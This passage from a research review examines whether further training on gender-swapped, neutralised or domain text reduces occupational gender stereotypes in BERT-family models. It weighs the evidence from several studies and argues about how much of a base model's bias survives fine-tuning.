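| "His" and "her" | 2.51 | 0.36 ± 0.12 | 2.55 | 0.47 ± 0.11 |
| Male and female names | 1.37 | 0.44 ± 0.07 | 1.82 | 0.11 ± 0.05 |

DistilBERT's scores also fell, to between 0.13 and 0.42. In the smaller BERT, the more likely pronoun ("he" or "she") was typically 2.4 times as likely as the other before training and about 6% more likely afterwards.

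The researchers credit the balanced text because the scores fell in all three models and for every set of gendered words, and tended to fall as training went on. BERT's accuracy at judging film reviews also changed by less than one percentage point. But the researchers trained no model on the same sentences without the swapped copies, so they can't rule out that further training in general contributed to the drop.

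Even so, the size of the fall makes the balancing a likely cause. Each sentence appeared once with "he" and once with "she". Unless another word revealed the gender, the best prediction a model could learn was an even split, which corresponds to a MALoR of zero. The smaller BERT came very close to zero. A general rise in the probability of "she" could not have caused this, because "nurse" and "secretary" already leaned female and would have moved further from zero. A loss of confidence could explain the fall only if it shrank the typical log ratio about sixteenfold.

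The researchers trained and tested the models on the same 60 occupations, so it is unclear how far the change extends beyond the training sentences. After 200 passes, the models may have learned to associate only these jobs more evenly with men and women. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) gives reason to suspect this. When researchers trained BERT on Wikipedia sentences with gendered words swapped, bias fell on a test that used gendered terms but not on the same test with first names.

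Two control models would make the result easier to interpret. One would train on the original sentences, each shown twice to keep the amount of training equal. The other would train on original sentences chosen so that "he" and "she" are equally common overall, but engineers are still mostly men and nurses mostly women. If the second control also scored near zero, balancing the pronouns overall would be enough to produce the result. If only training on the matched pairs gave a score near zero, the models must have learned from how the text links gender to particular jobs.

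### Training on the same text without the changes

Another Leiden bachelor thesis, *Reducing Gender Bias in a Dutch Language Model through Counterfactual Data Substitution* (Nastas, 2025), includes the missing comparison. Nastas trained one copy of BERTje on 619 fantasy stories told by Dutch children and another on a version in which a program had swapped the gender of about half the characters. Nastas compared the models on 100 sentences in the style of the stories, such as "The ____ fights with the dragon", with the ratio score that Faber later used.

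The model trained on the original stories was closer to neutral than BERTje on 62 of the 100 sentences, and the model trained on the swapped stories was closer than BERTje on 56. When the two trained models were compared directly, the original-story model was closer to neutral on 55 sentences and the swapped-story model on 45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nastas reports a test statistic of 3.39 for the 62 sentences, but that calculation treats the original-story model's count and BERTje's count as separate samples. The correct figure is about 2.4, which is still significant (p ≈ 0.02).

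The score fell without any swapping, and swapping did not detectably lower it further. Nastas suggests that the children's stories were already less stereotyped than the text BERTje had learned from, but the fall could equally have come from further training on any simple Dutch text. The swapping also produced some ungrammatical Dutch and turned more female pronouns and job words into male ones than the reverse, which may have undone part of its benefit. Scores for individual sentences were also erratic. In a sentence about a flower shop, the gap between the words for "saleswoman" and "salesman" grew from 3-fold to 79-fold after training on the original stories.

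A stereotype score can also fall because training damaged the model. *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover* (Thakur, Jain and colleagues, 2023) replaced gendered words in 100 Wikipedia passages with phrases such as "he or she" and trained BERT on the result. BERT's StereoSet stereotype score fell from 60.3 to 58.0, but its language modelling score also fell, from 84.2 to 78.7. If the original BERT had answered 16% of the items at random, its language modelling score would have fallen by the same amount, and its stereotype score would have dropped to about 58.6. Random answers could therefore account for roughly three quarters of the apparent improvement. When BERT was trained on only ten edited passages, they could account for all of it.

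Different measures can give conflicting results about whether edited text helped. In *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) trained the larger RoBERTa on text with gender-neutral nouns and "they" in place of "he" and "she". After one pass through the text, the model's CrowS-Pairs gender score improved from 60.2 to 56.3, but on RedditBias, a test built from Reddit sentences, it went from no significant gender bias to significant bias. After three passes, both tests showed little bias. Neither Bartl and Leavy nor Parihar and colleagues (2026), who studied BERT, trained a model on the unedited text. Parihar and colleagues compared their rewritten sentences with ordinary gender-swapped ones, which measures the benefit of rewriting over swapping but not the benefit of swapping itself.

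*Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) has the most closely matched comparison of edited and unedited text. It used two RoBERTa models, trained from scratch with the same settings on equal amounts of text. One was trained on 16 GB of books and Wikipedia, and the other on the same text after a program had changed the gender, race or age of some of the people in it. The two models had almost the same average accuracy on six language tasks, so a loss of ability is unlikely to explain a difference in bias.

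On HolisticBias, which tests whether a model assigns equal probability to sentences about different groups, the share of gender comparisons with a significant difference fell from 36.1% to 19.9%. On the CrowS-Pairs gender items, the score went from 52.3 to 51.9, a change of one sentence pair out of 262. The HolisticBias result is good evidence that edited text can change how a model treats gender. It is weaker evidence about stereotypes, because HolisticBias compares the groups with each other and does not test whether the model links women with nursing. For occupations, Sellam and colleagues' pronoun-swapping experiment, run over 25 seeds, remains the stronger evidence.

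## How much of the original model's stereotypes survives further training

Training BERT further on gender-swapped or feminist text lowered its bias scores, which suggests that new text can overwrite its gender associations. But some researchers argue that most of a retrained model's gender bias comes from its base model and that the new text adds little.

The two views differ over one quantity. Under the simple rule used earlier, with *b* for the model's own association, *c* for the corpus's and *n* for general drift, the model ends at

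$$(1-\lambda)\,b+\lambda c+n$$

and the share of the original association that survives is 1 − *λ*. A single model can't reveal this share if *c* and *n* are unknown. Two base models with different associations can, if they respond to the same text in the same way, because *c* and *n* cancel:

$$1-\lambda=\frac{\text{difference between the models after training}}{\text{difference between the models before training}}$$

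If two base models differ by 0.60 in their gender association for "nurse" and by 0.15 after training on the same hospital notes, a quarter of the original difference has survived.

### Seven base models and one set of film reviews

Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, came close to this design. They fine-tuned seven public models on 25,000 film reviews to classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. They used three versions of the training data: the original reviews, the reviews with gendered words removed, and a balanced set with a male and a female version of each review. They repeated this with three lists of gendered words, of 5, 17 and 341 pairs. This gave nine conditions per model and 63 classifiers in all, though the unmodified reviews count three times, once for each list.

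Like Anand, they measured bias by comparing a classifier's ratings of male and female versions of each test review, on a scale from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). Total bias is the average of the male rating minus the female rating, and absolute bias is the average absolute size of that difference. Bias was highly significant in 57 of the 63 classifiers, and 41 of those 57 favoured the male versions.

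The table gives the absolute bias for the longest word list.

| Base model | Reviews as written | Gendered words removed | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.0047 | 0.0045 | 0.0052 |
| BERT, smaller | 0.0056 | 0.0060 | 0.0055 |
| BERT, larger | 0.0082 | 0.0095 | 0.0101 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 0.0036 | 0.0038 | 0.0027 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 0.0044 | 0.0043 | 0.0041 |
| ALBERT, smaller | 0.0089 | 0.0080 | 0.0071 |
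| ALBERT, larger | 0.0172 | 0.0114 | 0.0101 |

On the unmodified reviews, the highest value is almost five times the lowest. Changing the reviews usually made much less difference, so Jentzsch and Turan concluded that the bias more likely came from the base models than from the reviews.

The study did not measure the base models before fine-tuning, so nobody knows whether the most biased classifiers started from the most stereotyped models. It reports that the seven models had learned from similar text and differed mainly in architecture and size. ALBERT's high bias values may therefore reflect a strong reaction to any change of wording. Less accurate classifiers tended to have higher absolute bias (correlation −0.48), which fits that explanation.

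The total bias suggests a larger role for the reviews. Averaged over all models and word lists, and ignoring direction, it was 0.0022 after training on reviews without gendered words and 0.0011 after training on balanced reviews. In the smaller RoBERTa, on the longest list, it fell from 0.0020 with the unmodified reviews to zero with the balanced ones. The balanced sets were twice as large, so the extra training may have contributed. On the 17-pair list, the larger ALBERT's preference reversed, which should not happen so easily if it was inherited from the base model. The model favoured male versions by 0.0130 after training on the unmodified reviews, and female versions by 0.0032 after training on the reviews without gendered words.

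The training task also limits what this experiment can show about domain corpora. Fill-in-the-blank training requires a model to predict a hidden "he" or "she" near "surgeon", but training to classify film reviews does not, so one would expect such associations to survive it. Their survival is therefore weak evidence that they would also survive in a model trained to fill in blanks in hospital notes.

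### Classifiers of biographies

In other experiments with classifiers, more of the bias seemed to come from the new data. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, fine-tuned BERT to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. They compared how often it correctly identified an occupation, such as surgeon, in women's and men's biographies. Adding random noise to BERT's word vectors before fine-tuning hardly changed the gaps between women and men. The share of women in an occupation's biographies predicted its gap better than BERT's own log-probability bias score did. But the two predictors overlap, because BERT had already learned from other text in which most nurses are women.

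When Baksi and colleagues gave each occupation more equal numbers of men's and women's biographies, the gaps in pretrained BERT stayed the same. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, had also found that such simple changes did not work on pretrained models. Baksi and colleagues then deleted the 75 words whose vectors were closest to "he" or "she", and the gaps shrank. A model that started from random weights had almost no gap after the same deletion. Any remaining gap in BERT must therefore have depended on its pretraining, either because stereotypes survived or because BERT was better at using subtler clues to gender.

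Researchers also disagree about whether a deliberate reduction in bias lasts. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that training a model to be less biased on one task, then fine-tuning it on another without further measures against bias, could make the final model less biased. Steed and colleagues concluded that reducing bias in the base model may not help after fine-tuning, although base models can still pass on prejudices.

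### Direct Bias after ten language tasks

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Different Corpora*, Babaeianjelodar, Lorenz and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the smaller BERT separately on ten labelled datasets, with 20 runs of three passes each. They measured Direct Bias, the average closeness of 320 occupation words to a gender direction *g*:

$$\frac{1}{320}\sum_{w}\lvert\cos(w,g)\rvert$$

The original BERT scored 0.0509.

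| Training data and task | Examples | Direct Bias | Rise over BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia: does a passage answer a question? | 104,744 | 0.0519 | 2% |
| Film reviews: favourable or not? | 67,350 | 0.0572 | 12% |
| Online comments: toxic or not? | 3,377 | 0.0628 | 23% |
| Quora: do two questions mean the same? | 363,871 | 0.0629 | 24% |
| News and Wikipedia: does one text follow from another? | 2,491 | 0.0667 | 31% |
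| Mixed sources: does one sentence follow from another? | 392,703 | 0.0718 | 41% |
| Fiction: whom does a pronoun refer to? | 636 | 0.0753 | 48% |
| News: do two sentences mean the same? | 3,669 | 0.0802 | 58% |
| Works on linguistics: is a sentence grammatical? | 8,551 | 0.0963 | 89% |
| Replies to online posts: is the post's author a man or a woman? | 10,000 | 0.1271 | 150% |

The paper's text reports eight increases, but all ten published scores are higher than BERT's. The researchers interpret the differences as gender bias that the model learned from each dataset. They were surprised that toxic comments raised the score less than several ordinary datasets did. When they read the comments, they found that most of the insults were about race or sexuality.

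The pronoun task gives a reason to doubt that interpretation. It had only 636 training examples, and the fine-tuned model was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Even so, the model's score rose by nearly half. The four smallest of the eight standard benchmark datasets also produced higher scores on average (0.080) than the four largest (0.061). If stereotypes in the text caused the increases, one would expect larger datasets to raise scores at least as much as smaller ones.

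The formula ignores the sign of each cosine, so it can't distinguish a stereotype from its opposite. The score can also rise when the model treats all jobs alike. If fine-tuning moved every occupation word to a cosine of 0.10, the score would double even though "nurse" and "engineer" had the same association. Schröder and colleagues found that this measure recovered very little of the gender skew they had planted in BERT's training text. The largest increase is more simply explained by the task, in which the labels were people's genders and training rewarded the model for detecting them.

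### News articles from five outlets

Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, used fill-in-the-blank training, so their results are more directly relevant to domain corpora. They trained five base models further, in one pass, on 4,354 articles from each of five news outlets. To build an emotion profile for each social group, they gave the models prompts such as "Why are stepmothers so ____?" and looked up the emotions that a published word list assigns to the top 200 answers.

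The researchers measured how similar the profiles of different groups were to each other within each model, then correlated these similarities before and after further training. A correlation of 1 means the pattern did not change. The table shows how far the correlation fell below 1 for the gender groups, such as wives, schoolboys and grandfathers.

| | BERT | RoBERTa | BART | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R | Average |
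|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| *Guardian* | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Reuters | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Fox News | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Breitbart | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.78 | |

A single pass over a few thousand articles changed the models noticeably, and some shifts were visible after about 1,000 articles. But much of the original pattern of stereotypes remained in BERT and RoBERTa. For every outlet except Reuters, the correlation between BERT before and after training on that outlet was between 0.53 and 0.77. By comparison, the highest correlation between any two separately trained models was 0.44, over all social groups.

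The size of the change depended more on the base model than on the outlet. The averages range from 0.26 to 0.78 across models, but only from 0.45 to 0.60 across outlets. This supports part of the opposing view, because the same articles changed RoBERTa little and XLM-R almost completely.

A fall in correlation does not show whether a model became more or less stereotyped, but some individual predictions became more sexist. After training on Fox News, RoBERTa's answers about women gained "late", "insecure" and "entitled" and lost "interesting" and "equal". Choenni and colleagues present these as selected examples and warn against firm conclusions about the outlets. They also found that training on fewer articles did not always produce a smaller change. Randomness could explain this, but they report no repeated runs that would show how much of the change was random.

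### Template sentences and later forgetting

Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) report in *Robust Debias* that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies social biases. They also trained models to predict the hidden word for a person in sentences made by inserting descriptions of people into templates. Their smallest set has 157,076 sentences about gender, race and religion. The two larger sets add sentences about other characteristics, such as age, but contain the same 53,215 sentences about gender. These are BERT's scores after ordinary training.

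| Sentences | StereoSet stereotype score | StereoSet language modelling score | SEAT, gender | CrowS-Pairs, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157,076 | 59.2 | 83.8 | 0.62 | 57.7 |
| 234,513 | 61.5 | 86.3 | 0.65 | 59.4 |
| 686,657 | 63.9 | 86.0 | 0.84 | 62.6 |

The paper gives no scores for the original models, so it does not show that further training amplified their stereotypes. Meade and colleagues ran the six SEAT gender tests on BERT before any further training, and the absolute scores average 0.62. If the two studies scored the model in the same way, further training on the smallest set left BERT's SEAT score unchanged.

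The larger sets produced higher scores, but they contained no additional sentences about gender that could explain the increase. Language modelling also improved, so the models may simply have become better at the kind of sentence the benchmarks use. Other models behaved differently. On the CrowS-Pairs gender items, ALBERT's score rose from 40.2 with the smallest set to 67.9 with the largest, while DistilBERT's fell from 40.3 to 36.7, further against the stereotype.

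A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix addresses more directly what survives further training. Gandhi and colleagues first used their own method to reduce a model's bias on the smallest set. The method gives extra weight to the sentences the model predicts worst. They then trained the same model on sentences about other characteristics.

| BERT after their method | SEAT, gender | CrowS-Pairs, gender |
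|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.25 | 52.3 |
| Then 77,437 sentences on other characteristics | 0.26 | 53.8 |
| Then 529,581 sentences on other characteristics | 0.55 | 56.1 |

Nearly all of the reduction in bias remained after the shorter second stage, but the longer one undid much of it. The researchers describe the method as stable, but the SEAT score more than doubled. The paper mentions both a single training run per method and averages over five seeds, so the role of chance variation is unclear. If the pattern is real, new associations can fade even when the later text is about something else.

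### Where gender information sits in the network

*Is She Even Relevant?* tracks how quickly a Dutch BERT first acquires gender information during its 100 passes over the books. The researchers saved the model throughout training and tested each saved version with a linear classifier, which looked for a straight boundary between the vectors of male and female words. The classifier was right about 50% of the time at the start, over 68% after two passes and about 92% from the twentieth pass onwards. The model's error at predicting hidden words also dropped suddenly between the sixteenth and twentieth passes, so gender information seems to develop along with general language ability.

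The information about gender was spread over many of the 768 numbers in each vector. The most informative number alone gave 77% accuracy, but accuracy stayed above 92% without it. Further training therefore can't erase this information by changing one number.

The researchers also tested whether a clear cue in a sentence could override a learned stereotype. They gave the finished model sentences such as "She is a plumber" and checked whether the occupation's vector lay on the male or female side of the boundary. The vector was on the correct side in 82.5% of sentences where the occupation matched the stereotype for the person's gender, compared with 43.7% where it did not.

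The separate results for job titles without a feminine ending can be rearranged to show how little the cue mattered.

| Share of occupation vectors on the female side | Sentence about a man | Sentence about a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Typically male occupations | 7% | 9% |
| Typically female occupations | 60% | 60% |

The type of occupation made a difference of more than 50 percentage points, while the person's stated gender made a difference of at most two. The gender association in the occupation word itself therefore hardly changed with the stated gender, although the vectors of other words in the sentence may still have encoded that gender. A feminine ending had a strong effect, putting 83% of typically male occupations and 97% of typically female ones on the female side. Since this model had no base model, the association between occupation and gender came from the books.

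Changing a model's weights can alter stereotypes that a sentence in its input cannot. In *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025) compared the original BERT with models trained further on text from one field and models trained from scratch on the same text. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

Further training barely changed how the vectors clustered, but they carried more information about the field after it. On a measure where lower values mean tighter, better separated clusters, BERT scored 1.28 on a set of online comments, a further-trained model 1.32 and a model trained from scratch 1.48. The average accuracy of a simple classifier that used the vectors to judge film reviews rose from 81.4% to 87.1% with further training. Improvements appeared in all layers and were larger when the further-training text shared more phrases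 with the task.

The study does not measure gender, but its results make it plausible that some of the original model's stereotypes survive further training. The broad arrangement BERT learned from books and Wikipedia stays in place, while words and distinctions that matter in the new text change. The results also give another reason to distrust SEAT scores after further training. In the film-review test, accuracy rose by 10.9 points with the vector at the start symbol, which May and colleagues used for BERT, and by 5.7 points with the average of all word vectors. A start-symbol vector that changes so much can produce a different SEAT score even if the model has learned no new stereotype.

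### Why the studies disagree

The training task explains part of the disagreement. Jentzsch and Turan used labels unrelated to gender, and the base model seemed to matter most. Bartl et al. trained BERT to predict hidden words in gender-swapped passages, and its occupational associations weakened sharply. But the task can't be the whole explanation, because Choenni et al. and Gandhi et al. both used fill-in-the-blank training and still reached different kinds of conclusion.

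The total amount of further training text is a poor predictor of how much of the original model's stereotypes survives. More text went with higher scores in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, but with lower scores among Babaeianjelodar and colleagues' benchmark datasets. The number of training sentences that link gender with the tested words probably matters more. A few thousand well-chosen passages can change how BERT associates gender with occupations, while hundreds of thousands of Quora questions may hardly mention occupations.

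Differences in measurement are probably the largest cause. Absolute bias, Direct Bias and the fall in correlation between emotion profiles all record a reaction or change, but none shows whether a model links particular jobs or traits with the gender people expect. One of these measures could show a large change even if most of the original stereotypes survived, or no change even if they reversed.

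Two experiments with text altered to weaken stereotypes allow rough estimates of the surviving share. If the text is neutral, *c* is zero and the remaining strength of the associations is simply 1 − *λ*. In Bartl and colleagues' results it is about 0.27. In the MultiBERTs experiment, the bias correlation was 0.423 at first, 0.261 after further training on pronoun-swapped text, and 0.192 in new copies trained only on that text. If the new copies show the lowest value that this text can produce, the surviving share is

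$$\frac{0.261-0.192}{0.423-0.192}\approx0.30$$

Both estimates are uncertain. The first comes from a single training run, and the second depends on a difference of 0.069 that was not statistically significant, so the true share in the second case could be zero. Both also come from training on text that experimenters altered to weaken stereotypes. Ordinary hospital notes or court judgments contain less about most occupations, so training on them would probably leave more of BERT's original associations in place.
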